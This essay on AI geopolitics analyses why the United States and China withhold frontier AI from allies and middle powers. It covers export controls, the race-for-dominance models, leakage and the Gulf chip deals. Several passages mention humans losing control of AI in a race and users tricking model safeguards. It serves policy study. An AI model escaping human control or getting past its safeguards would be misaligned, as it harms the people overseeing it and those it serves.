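# Why the United States and China Resist Sharing Advanced AI with Middle Powers

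## What could be shared, who holds it, and why a bargain is needed

A country that builds no leading AI models has to use foreign ones, and the government of the country they come from can refuse it access. Almost every country is in this position, because American and Chinese companies build nearly all frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The United States and China also have most of the world's compute, the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. Hospitals in Germany, banks in Japan and ministries in Canada can mostly buy what they need as ordinary customers, but only if the companies choose to sell it and export controls allow it. Export controls are legal rules that require a government's permission before a technology goes to foreign countries or people.

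The United States and China have been slow to offer other countries more than this unless they can count on something in return. Whether that reluctance is reasonable depends largely on what the other country wants, because some kinds of access require little from the giver and can be withdrawn at any time, while others are permanent.

### Three things to share

Such offers are usually called benefit sharing. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, defines it as efforts to help people in other countries get the economic or social benefits of AI, and get them sooner. To count as benefit sharing, a state or company must deliberately widen access to AI's inputs, systems or profits beyond what markets would spread anyway. A German firm that pays the list price for an American chatbot benefits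 from AI, but this is an ordinary purchase rather than benefit sharing.

Dennis and colleagues identify three things that could be shared: the resources used to develop AI, access to finished systems, and the money AI generates.

Development resources are compute, technical talent, data and knowledge of how to train models. Sharing them requires the giver to give up more than any other form of sharing does. Advanced chips are scarce, so sending them abroad leaves fewer for the giver's own developers, and Dennis and colleagues warn that moving such resources away from the leading developers could slow progress at the frontier. Some resources are easier to withdraw than others. A provider that rents out computing power over the internet can adjust or withdraw it at any time. Chips in a foreign data centre stay there, although the seller can refuse to supply the next generation. A company cannot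 take back training methods once it has shared them. None of these resources is worth much alone. Chips are of little use without engineers, for example, so a country that wants to build its own models has to ask for several resources at once.

Developers seem to give up much less when they share access to finished systems. The model usually stays on the developer's servers, and users reach it through an application or an API, a connection that lets other software send it requests. Each request uses some of the developer's computing power, normally for a fee, and carries some risk of misuse, but the developer gives up nothing else. It can also cut off access, as the June 2026 suspension of foreign access showed. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, the trained parameters that make up the model, and run it on their own machines, so the developer loses exclusive control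 of the model and cannot recall it. Companies seem to prefer models they can switch off. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, API access was the most common type of release among the notable models of 2025, at 45 out of 95.

Sharing the financial proceeds of AI transfers no capability. Dennis and colleagues discuss a "Windfall Clause", under which AI companies would promise in advance to donate part of any profits above some very high threshold, and a public fund that would buy shares in AI companies and pay the dividends out internationally. The giver could not recover past payments but could stop future ones. Wealthy countries have a poor record on comparable promises. In 2023, only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7 percent of national income in aid. Money may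 also not help the countries at issue here. Germany, for example, already has plenty, and more would not let it buy technology that export controls forbid.

Access that the provider can withdraw is safer to give but riskier to rely on. Dennis and colleagues observe that a country that plans around promised benefits and then loses them could end up more vulnerable than if it had been promised nothing. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, go further and object to the word "sharing", because it may describe what is really dependency. That objection seems too strong for open weights, which the recipient keeps, but it is fair for access through a company's servers.

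### Where the compute, models, people and money are

The newest estimate of who has the compute is in *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI. It is an October 2026 count, based on customs records, of where AI chips have ended up since 2022. The main source on talent is the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, a September 2026 study by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports its headline numbers. The investment figures come from a Stanford report, with the world total taken from Oninvest's *Who will be out of work*, which cites that report.

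| | United States | China | Everyone else | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% | Epoch AI |
| Notable models released in 2025 | 50 | 30 | South Korea 5; Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong 1 each | Stanford HAI |
| Where top AI researchers worked in 2025 | 34.2% | 40.6% | about 25% | The Information |
| Private AI investment in 2025 | $285.9bn (83%) | about $12.4bn (4%) | about $46bn (13%) | Stanford HAI, Oninvest |

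Many writers still use older figures for the American and Chinese shares of compute. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, puts the American share at about 75 percent and the Chinese share at 15 percent. Those figures come from Epoch AI's data for May 2025, which measured the performance of large computing clusters. The October 2026 estimate counts chips instead, so the difference between 15 and 10 percent does not mean that China's share fell.

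The Chinese figure is also the less certain of the two. Federal Reserve staff (2026), using Epoch AI's cluster data, treated the Chinese figures as a lower bound because they cover only verified systems. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip used as the common unit of AI compute) into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total compute. The plausible range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. This uncertainty does not change the position of countries other than the United States and China. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that by 2031 China will own around 15 percent of the world's compute, Europe around 5 percent and all other countries outside the United States around 11 percent, which would leave the American share a little under 70 percent.

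The count of models makes the countries in the fourth column look stronger in AI than they are. Epoch AI's staff judge which models are "notable" and can also include a model for its historical significance or heavy citation, so a notable model may be far from the frontier. Dror Poleg charts the same database by the computing power used in training and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of that computing power.

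Talent is the only measure on which China leads, and it took the lead recently. In 2022 the United States had 46.4 percent of top researchers and China had 27.1 percent. The change came largely from Chinese researchers choosing to stay in China, and much less from researchers leaving the United States. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traced 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who had worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions. Stanford HAI describes the United States as home to more AI talent than any other country, but its data on people exclude China. The share held by third countries barely changed, since the United States and China together had about 74 percent of top researchers in 2022 and about 75 percent in 2025.

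The gap between US and Chinese AI investment is probably narrower than private investment figures suggest. Stanford HAI cautions that these figures understate Chinese spending, since state-run guidance funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023.

Data is much harder to count. Dennis and colleagues report that some of the largest known training sets contain more than 15 trillion tokens (word fragments), or roughly 128 million books' worth of text. Developers collect this from the public web, licensing deals, paid labelling and, increasingly, the output of other AI models. But Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of the datasets behind several of their most resource-intensive models, so it is hard to see how anyone could work out national shares. Data may well concentrate too, because good synthetic data requires a good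 model to generate it. But synthetic data has not yet replaced human data in the main phase of training, and according to one set of projections, the supply of human text will run out between 2026 and 2032. If that is right, records that other countries have never put online could become worth trading.

### Middle powers, bottlenecks and smaller allies

The countries with most at stake are called middle powers, a term with no agreed definition. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) note that scholars of international relations define it by military and material strength, regional influence, behaviour in international institutions, or how a country's diplomats describe it. Writers on AI have narrowed the term. Anton Leicht, whose work Schwab and colleagues discuss, uses it for the most advanced economies outside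 the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues object that this leaves out countries such as Kenya, Nigeria and Brazil, whose draft AI rules are consequential. They prefer to define a middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or regulation affects how others deploy AI.

Even the criterion "hosts no frontier developer" requires a threshold. Schwab and colleagues use the one in a Californian law, which is 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada both release general-purpose models, but their estimated training compute is below that threshold.

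The best definition of a middle power depends on the question. Schwab and colleagues want to know who writes rules for AI, and Kenya belongs on the list for that purpose. A negotiation over access depends on what a country can offer or withhold, and a draft law gives it little to offer. For that question, it fits better to define a middle power by economic weight, as an advanced or large economy outside the United States and China that does not build leading models, such as Japan, Germany, Canada or India.

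This still groups together countries in very different situations. Some of them control a bottleneck, a supply that AI development needs and few others can provide. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print circuits onto advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures almost every leading AI chip, and South Korean firms are the largest makers of the fast memory those chips require. Losing such a supply can have severe effects. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that without foreign memory the share could be around 1 percent by 2028. Washington also had to coordinate its chip controls against China with Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

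A smaller ally has no such leverage, because it relies on a great power for its security and has little it can withhold in return. For example, a Baltic state that depends on American troops and imports all its AI chips would suffer if it lost access to American models, but cutting off its own exports in protest would not noticeably affect any American AI company. The two categories can overlap. Taiwan holds perhaps the most important bottleneck and also depends on the United States for its defence, which must limit how hard it can bargain.

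### What a great power could ask for

A moral claim to advanced AI does not give governments a self-interested reason to share it. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, on grounds that include human rights, the luck of where one is born and the shared knowledge on which every invention draws. This could suggest that access should not be a matter for bargaining. But the paper acknowledges that the human-rights argument weakens once people's basic needs are met. That argument therefore helps Japan or Germany less than it helps a poor country, and their claims depend more on the argument from shared knowledge. What governments have given so far is modest. The American export credit bank approved nearly $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 to help poorer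 countries buy American AI.

Another reply, which Dennis and colleagues take seriously, is that no bargain is needed because markets will provide access. By early 2025 the leading chatbots were available in most countries and prices were falling fast, and open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by months. The reply may well be correct for everyday uses. It is much less convincing for the newest systems and for large amounts of compute, which Dennis and colleagues expect states to be least willing to share because these have the most strategic value.

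That leaves the guaranteed return, which is something the great power can count on receiving in exchange for access. The simplest kind is payment, which a buyer can make in advance. Another is a continuing supply of goods such as lithography machines or memory chips. A third is investment. For example, SoftBank of Japan and MGX of Abu Dhabi are partners in Stargate, a venture that, according to Stanford HAI, plans to put between $100 billion and $500 billion into data centres in the United States by 2029. A great power may also want policy alignment, such as help enforcing export controls against its rival or diplomatic support for its approach to AI. Finally, it may want safety commitments, in which the recipient accepts common standards or agrees not to develop certain dangerous systems itself. The model for these commitments is Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that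 promoted civilian nuclear technology while trying to contain the risk of weapons.

These vary widely in how well anyone can guarantee them. Money already received is certain. A new government can reverse a promise to keep Chinese equipment out of a telephone network, and a promise not to train a dangerous model is worth little unless someone can check that it is kept.

The governments doing the bargaining do not own the AI they are bargaining over. Industry produced more than 90 percent of the notable models of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of that year. The government can use export controls to block a sale that a company wants to make, but a company can also refuse to sell. Segal raises the possibility that AI firms could cut weaker states off from data, compute or models in a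 dispute over taxes or content moderation. Access therefore requires the consent of both the government and the company, and they want different things. An ally's vote at the United Nations may please the State Department, but it brings the company no revenue. Canada could reach a full agreement with Washington and still be refused by the company that owns the model, which might prefer to use its scarce chips to serve customers at home.

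## The case for withholding the strongest systems

A company may want to sell its best model abroad, but its own government may object. The objection concerns the strongest systems and has little to do with the chatbots that German hospitals and Japanese banks already use. Those who object worry that sharing the strongest systems would give away a military advantage, that terrorists could misuse them, and that the systems would leak through allies to the rival great power. They also think that even a small lead could become permanent once AI speeds up AI research.

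### What a lead could be worth

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, argues that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 soldiers and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks. The coalition's technology was better but not miraculous, and consisted of guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, and tank scopes that could see through darkness and dust.

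The comparison leaves out nuclear weapons. Iraq had none, whereas China could answer a lost conventional war with a nuclear strike, so an AI lead would be decisive against China only if it also weakened China's deterrent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how some analysts think AI could do this, by locating an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers or by making an impenetrable missile defence possible. The paper also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could thwart such schemes and would be hard for even a superintelligence to overcome. If Fearon is right, a lead is worth much less than Aschenbrenner supposes, though it would still matter for espionage, cyberattacks and wars that stay below the nuclear threshold.

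In cyber operations, the value of a lead depends on secrecy. Suppose an American model finds a flaw in a widely used router. American intelligence agencies can exploit the flaw as long as nobody else knows about it. If twenty allies have the same model, one of them will probably find the flaw too and tell the manufacturer, and the repair will reach Chinese routers. It will also reach American routers, so this is a good argument for withholding the model only if the government cares more about attacking than about defending.

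### How a small lead could grow

A lead of a few months would matter much more if it grew, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) explains why it might. A developer whose AI could do the work of a leading AI researcher could run thousands of copies of it day and night. If this made research ten times as fast, the developer would make a decade of progress in a year. A rival that automated its research two months later would be twenty months behind, measured at the old pace.

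*Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* (Amadori and colleagues, 2025) bases its model of world politics on the idea that once AI automates the main bottlenecks in AI research, the country with the best AI also improves its AI fastest, so its lead can only widen. In the model, that country can then turn its lead into overwhelming military power. Each superpower therefore races for a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no other actor could resist it. The race ends in one of three ways: one superpower dominates the world, a superpower that is about to lose attacks while it still can, or humans lose control of the AI. Middle powers can do little to change this. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay the race by refusing to supply the superpowers, but Amadori and colleagues expect the superpowers to replace them within a handful of years. Allies are left with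 the "Vassal's Wager" of backing one superpower and hoping that it wins and then treats them kindly.

A great power that believed this model would have almost no reason to share its best systems. An ally's copy might help the rival catch up, and a country that expects to dominate the world soon has little need for an ally's payments. However, the model is a warning about where the race leads, and Amadori and colleagues do not recommend withholding. Amadori works for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence.

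The case also depends on three assumptions, all of which must hold. It requires that states fail to agree on any way to prevent dangerous AI, that AI automates the research that produces better AI without some other bottleneck taking over, and that the resulting lead turns into military power before rivals can respond. The last assumption seems the most doubtful, because even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production, as sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues point out. Amadori and colleagues themselves offer no detailed forecast for a world in which progress levels off first. In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues call the belief in a decisive first-mover advantage the "dominance doctrine" and count it as one of three main expert views.

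An economic model from the research organisation RAND gives a better idea of when a lead grows and when it fades. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, follows the gap between a leading and a trailing economy in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have. With ordinary technologies, rivals imitate the leader, and the central estimate is that the quality gap shrinks by about 15 percent a year. To see what automated research could change, Sytsma starts from the current pace of AI software, which improves enough every six months to double what the same chips can do. That is a growth rate of about 1.4 a year. Suppose automation makes this four times as fast, which adds three times 1.4, and suppose only the leader has it. Sytsma then assumes that half of software progress matters for overall quality and that a quarter of the speed-up survives as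 a lead after rivals have copied what they can:

0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

Sytsma rounds this down to 0.5 and uses it as the upper limit. At that rate, the gap would grow by a factor of about 1.65 each year.

Secrecy affects how much of the speed-up survives. If sharing made copying easier and cut that share from a quarter to a tenth, the rate would fall to about 0.2. Withholding would therefore have real value, but the leader's advantage would grow even without it. Both results depend on only the leader having automated research, but an ally with full use of the leader's best system would have it too. Sytsma also assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and leaves out misuse and loss of control, so the figures illustrate a mechanism and are not a forecast.

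The same model contains a reason to share. Sytsma finds that a lead can become permanent without self-improving AI if wide use produces data that improves the leader's AI systems and income that pays for more hardware. In that case, a leader that turned away foreign customers could give up some of the data and income that keep it ahead.

### Misuse and leakage

The case is easier to make for misuse, because it does not depend on the idea of a decisive advantage. A small group could do serious harm with a model that can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus or break into a power grid's control system. Hendrycks and colleagues want such capabilities to be handled somewhat like the ingredients of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Governments would keep track of advanced chips, developers would protect model weights from theft, and safeguards would stop publicly available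 models from helping with weapons.

This plan works only if dangerous capabilities depend on things that are scarce enough to guard. If a terrorist can download an equally capable open-weight model, withholding the best American model achieves little. The safeguards also have to withstand users who try to trick the model. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that controls only gain time, so the delay has to be useful, for example because governments use it to improve their defences against a new disease.

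Hendrycks and colleagues also direct these controls at rogue actors rather than allied governments, so the controls could still allow sharing with a country such as Canada. They even argue against an American attempt to monopolise superintelligence, because they expect rivals to sabotage any project that threatens to dominate them. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, summarises the threatened sabotage as cyberattacks on data centres or even physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure. *Superintelligence Strategy* also leaves room for "negotiated benefit-sharing" later. It therefore supports withholding AI from allies less strongly than its hawkish reputation might suggest.

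*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) suggests that tight control of AI could reduce the risk of misuse but increase the risk of war. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to frontier AI development. They rate the risk of misuse as high if governments mostly leave AI companies alone, and low if the United States runs a single national project and tries to establish control over AI worldwide. They rate the risk of war as medium in the first case and high in the second. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements.

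To justify withholding its strongest AI systems from Canada as well as from terrorists, a great power has to argue that Canada might fail to keep them secure. This leakage argument has some historical support. Klaus Fuchs, who passed the design of the atomic bomb to the Soviet Union, came to Los Alamos with the British delegation.

Advanced AI technology shared with an ally could reach a rival in several ways. A company in the allied country could resell chips, and Hendrycks and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which chips licensed for Singapore go elsewhere. Hackers could steal weights from an allied data centre, engineers could take training methods to a new employer, and a rival could train its own model on a better model's answers. Each extra copy of the weights adds to the risk, because a rival needs to steal only one. If each data centre holding the weights had an independent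 5 percent chance of losing them to theft in a given year, ten centres would have about a 40 percent chance of at least one theft that year.

The argument is much weaker for access through an API, since a spy inside a Canadian ministry could steal some of the model's answers but not the model. The case for denying allies API access has to rest mostly on the dangers of imitation and misuse, which the developer can at least monitor.

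### Relative gains, and why they might apply to an ally

According to an older argument from international relations, a state should worry about its partner's gains even if nothing leaks. Liberal institutionalists held that states could cooperate without a world government and that international institutions could help them do it. Joseph Grieco replied in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) that they had misunderstood why states refuse to cooperate. A state may fear that its partner will cheat, but it may also turn down an honest deal because the partner would gain more and could later use the difference against it. Scholars call this a concern for relative gains, meaning what a state gains compared with others rather than in total.

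Grieco expressed the concern as a formula:

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

Here *V* is the state's own gain, *W* is its partner's gain, and *k* measures how much the state minds the gap between them. Grieco expected *k* to be smaller for a long-standing ally than for an enemy, and larger when a gain converts easily into power. If the United States shared a frontier model with Japan, *k* would be lower because Japan is an ally but higher because the model converts easily into power.

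Robert Powell, in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), traced the concern about relative gains to the threat of war. The states in his model care only about their own welfare, but a state that gains less than its partner today can be hurt later if the partner finds it worthwhile to attack. When war would be too damaging to the attacker to be worthwhile, that danger goes away and the states can cooperate. By this reasoning, the United States has little to fear if Canada gains more than it does from a shared model, because Canada is not going to invade.

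*Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991) showed that the number of states also matters. When there are only two, any advantage one gains is the other's disadvantage, but this effect weakens as the number of states grows. If a state compares itself with the average of ten others and one of them gains 10, the average rises by only 1. A state that refuses good deals also falls behind all the states that accept them. Snidal allowed, however, that relative gains may still affect the pattern of cooperation when a small number of states matter most.

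AI seems to fit that exception. The United States has many possible partners but only one serious rival, so it has little reason to mind Japan's gains and a strong reason to mind China's. Three reasons could still lead it to treat an ally's gain as a loss. The strongest is leakage, since part of what Japan gains may become China's. The second is that alliances change. Weights that an ally receives today will still work after an election that brings in a hostile government, and the United States cannot know who will be using them in ten years. The third is bargaining power. An ally that needs American permission every month has to listen to American requests about export controls or trade, but it could refuse them if it had its own copy. This last reason counts against giving weights away but hardly against hosted access, which the United States can withdraw.

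A small example shows how these concerns combine. The numbers are only illustrative. Suppose that sharing a system returns 10 to the United States, gives an ally 20 and leaks 3 to China. The United States counts each unit of the ally's gain as a loss of 0.2 and each unit of China's gain as a loss of 2. If the return is certain, the result is:

10 − (0.2 × 20) − (2 × 3) = 10 − 4 − 6 = 0

The United States only breaks even, although the deal's total gains far exceed its total losses. Now suppose the return has a probability of 0.6, perhaps because the ally's next government might break its promise. The expected return falls to 6, so the net result for the United States is 6 − 4 − 6 = −4. The losses stay the same because they come from the access itself, which the ally already has when it decides whether to keep its promise. A great power with these concerns would therefore insist on a guaranteed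 return.

Most of the loss comes from the leak. Without it, the deal would be worth 6 with a certain return and 2 with the uncertain one. If the leak remained but the United States did not mind the ally's gain, the deal would be worth 4 and 0. A great power that wants to share more therefore gains more from securing the system than from trusting its ally's ambitions.

### How well the case survives its replies

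The most common reply is that controls do not stop the spread of AI for long. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that leads in AI erode much faster than talk of an arms race suggests, and cites a comparison in which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent to 1.7 percent in about a year. *The Great AI Game*, a 2026 report from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, describes a "rubber band" effect in which open models repeatedly catch up with the frontier within months. It adds that this may not last, because leading companies are trying to protect their models from cheaper imitation. Rendall and colleagues cite other writers who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived.

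In the example, suppose that two of the three units that leak to China would have reached it anyway. Sharing then causes a leak of only 1, so the deal is worth 4 if the return is certain and breaks even if the return has a probability of 0.6. Chinese spies who can steal a model from an allied data centre may also be able to steal it from an American one, in which case withholding it from the ally protects rather little.

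A defender of withholding can answer that a delay of a few months matters if AI research is about to speed up. That is true if the lead compounds, but otherwise the delay is worth less, and the great power has annoyed its allies when it could have asked for something in return for access. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* argues that American leadership can shape how AI spreads only for a short and probably shrinking period.

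The assumptions that make a lead valuable also make it dangerous to pursue. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that if superintelligence really would give a decisive military advantage, a race for it would greatly increase the risks of great-power war and loss of control. They call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as it believes the other will too. It is not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. This matters for the theory above because Snidal found that relative gains are much less important when the underlying situation is not a prisoner's dilemma. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet seem intent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, withholding everything on the assumption of a race could help start one. This objection is strongest against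 a bid for dominance and much weaker against keeping a model that can design viruses away from the public.

Allies that a great power shuts out may also defend themselves less well. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a qualitative model of competition between states, predicts that countries and alliances without their own AI will be at a strategic disadvantage. It does not measure how much worse their defences become, so the claim rests mainly on reasoning, which is fairly strong for cyber defence. American forces use ports, telephone networks and power grids in allied countries, and an attacker with a good model could find weaknesses in them before a defender with an older one does. An ally that lost access in a suspension like the one in June 2026 would face that problem immediately.

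If this is right, the example above should not count the ally's gain entirely as a loss to the United States, because at least part of it is a benefit. Valuing each unit of that gain at plus 0.2 instead of minus 0.2 changes the result from 0 to 8 with a certain return, and from −4 to 4 with the uncertain one, with the same leak to China. A great power could get some of this benefit without handing over a system by running the model on its own servers, searching the ally's networks for flaws and sending back the repairs. But the ally would then have to let a foreign government or company inspect its most sensitive networks, and would still depend on that government or company to keep searching.

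## The American case for selling access instead of sharing it

A sale removes much of the uncertainty about what an ally will give in return, because the customer pays when it receives access. The Trump administration prefers this approach and wants as many countries as possible to buy American AI. In a speech published by the Hudson Institute, Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, said the United States must ensure "American-led systems are the global default".

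### What the seller gains

American companies spend heavily on data centres and on training frontier models, and revenue from foreign customers helps pay for both. In Sytsma's model, this revenue also helps a leader stay ahead.

The administration also values AI exports because they deny China market share. The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, warns that countries unable to buy American AI will turn to America's rivals. There is a precedent in telephone networks. Huawei sold cheap equipment across much of the world in the 2010s, and Washington then spent years persuading governments to remove it.

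The American side also gains when customers find it costly to leave. Suppose a ministry values an American system at 100 a year and the best open-weight alternative at 80, and both cost the same to run. The difference of 20 is the frontier premium, the advantage of the best models over cheaper alternatives. It is also the most the American side can ask for, in money or policy, before the ministry does better with the alternative. A few years later, the ministry has trained its staff on the American system and connected its databases to it, so switching would cost the equivalent of 30 a year. The American side can now ask for 50. A ministry that expects this will demand a discount at the start or keep a second supplier, so the seller gains less from lock-in than the extra 30 a year.

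Selling a country American AI can deny China a customer and lock that customer in, but these benefits come largely from different products. A country that cannot buy an American model can already download a Chinese open-weight one, so refusing the sale probably does give China a user. But customers can switch models fairly easily, because an application built for one API can often use another after modest changes. Chips are harder to replace, since programs written for Nvidia's chips need a lot of work before they run well on others. Yet Huawei makes so few AI chips that a Gulf state refused by Nvidia would mostly have gone without. Selling chips to keep China out of a market therefore makes more sense as preparation for a time when Huawei can export in volume.

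### From rationing chips to promoting them

The Biden administration also wanted the world to use American AI, but it wanted to decide how much of the hardware each country could have. In January 2025, during the administration's last week, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. This rule divided the world into three tiers.

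| Tier | Examples | Imports of advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 18 close allies and partners | Britain, Canada, Germany, Japan, Taiwan | No limit |
| Most other countries | India, Israel, Poland, the Baltic states, the United Arab Emirates | About 50,000 H100s per country in total through 2027, or 100,000 with a government agreement |
| Countries under an American arms embargo | China, Russia, Iran | Almost none |

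The limits had several exceptions. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count towards a country's cap. A company in a capped country could buy up to 320,000 chips over two years if it met American security standards. Large cloud companies from the United States and its close allies could build data centres in capped countries without a licence for each one. In return, they had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI compute in the United States and those allies, and no more than 7 percent in any one capped country. The rule also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but exempted companies based in the United States and its close allies.

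Under this arrangement, a capped country such as Poland would have got a known quota. The quota would have risen only if Polish companies accepted American security standards or the government aligned its technology policies with Washington's. The United States could have ended sales by changing the rule or refusing a licence, and Poland's only recourse would have been to stop buying.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule. It objected that the rule burdened American companies and insulted dozens of countries by placing them in a second tier. The second objection had some force, since that tier included NATO allies such as Poland and the Baltic states. But the withdrawal also removed the published terms on which a capped country could have got more chips, and left it to negotiate case by case, which probably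 favours rich buyers with something to offer. On the same day, BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could break American export rules, which made the main alternative to American chips riskier to buy.

The AI Action Plan made the new approach policy two months later. It proposed exporting the "full stack", meaning chips, models, software, applications and technical standards together, to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". It also called for those countries to copy American export controls, and suggested tariffs and extraterritorial rules for countries that supplied what Washington had banned. An executive order issued the same day created the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose a complete package, the Commerce Department chooses among the proposals, and the chosen groups can seek government loans, guarantees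 and diplomatic help. A foreign buyer pays for a working system, possibly on easier credit. Washington can still block a sale, because being chosen does not replace an export licence. EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia* (2026) notes that the federal help is also conditional.

American companies have shown plenty of interest in the programme. IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reported that it had received 78 applications by July 2026, three times what officials had expected, and that officials were worried about staff shortages. The Commerce Department chose the first 33 packages in November. Companies could apply for help with specific foreign opportunities only from 30 November, according to Sina's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026). Sixteen months after the executive order, the programme had approved packages but was only starting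 to match them to foreign buyers.

It is also hard to tell how much of this trade would have happened without the programme. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the government should use the programme as economic statecraft and avoid approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. If Microsoft would have sold a Japanese bank the same cloud service anyway, the United States has gained nothing from the programme, though the bank may have got a cheaper loan. The programme would matter more for a buyer that companies consider too poor or too risky to serve without public money.

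### The Gulf deals

The largest sales came from direct negotiation. During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, about as much power as five large nuclear reactors produce. G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, is building it. OpenAI, Oracle and other partners planned to use the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. G42's share alone would have been up to 100,000 chips a year, twice what the Biden rule would have allowed the whole country over three years without special status.

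The UAE had already pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. In return for access, it also promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, to bring its security rules closer to American ones, and to stop chips from reaching third parties. American companies would run much of the new capacity. G42 had made a similar concession earlier, removing Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024.

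Saudi Arabia made a similar bargain. It pledged $600 billion of investment in May 2025 and raised the figure to nearly $1 trillion that November. Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, planned to buy several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years, starting with 18,000.

Washington licensed the chips more slowly than planned. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, if they met strict security and reporting requirements. Each allotment is large, but it is about a third of what G42 alone was supposed to get every year.

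The investment pledges deserve at least as much doubt. The UAE's $1.4 trillion pledge is more than twice its annual economic output. Its sovereign funds are among the largest in the world, but they would have invested heavily in the United States anyway, so some of the money is probably not a payment for chips. The timing offers a more convincing guarantee. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that Washington had approved the first licences for American companies' projects in the UAE only after Abu Dhabi had drawn up plans to match them with investment in the United States, dollar for dollar. If each side delivers in instalments, neither can gain much by cheating on any one of them. Washington can refuse the next licence and Abu Dhabi can hold back the next investment, which limits either side's loss to one round.

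To limit leakage, Washington relies on American companies to operate many of the machines. Delivering chips in instalments does not help, because chips that have arrived stay in Abu Dhabi. American operation makes the chips harder to smuggle, but it does less to stop a Chinese company from renting their computing power through a subsidiary.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American-led group of countries that want to secure the supplies AI depends on, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counts seven founding signatories in December 2025 and 25 by August 2026. The Netherlands, Germany, India and the European Union have joined, but Canada has not. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* defends the group overall but lists Canada's absence among the criticisms of it.

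Under the *Pax Silica Declaration*, signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full stack of technologies behind the AI economy. The declaration encourages countries to work together in areas that include "frontier foundation models", but it names no model, quantity or date, and does not define a trusted partner. The European Commission has confirmed that the declaration is not legally binding, according to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times.

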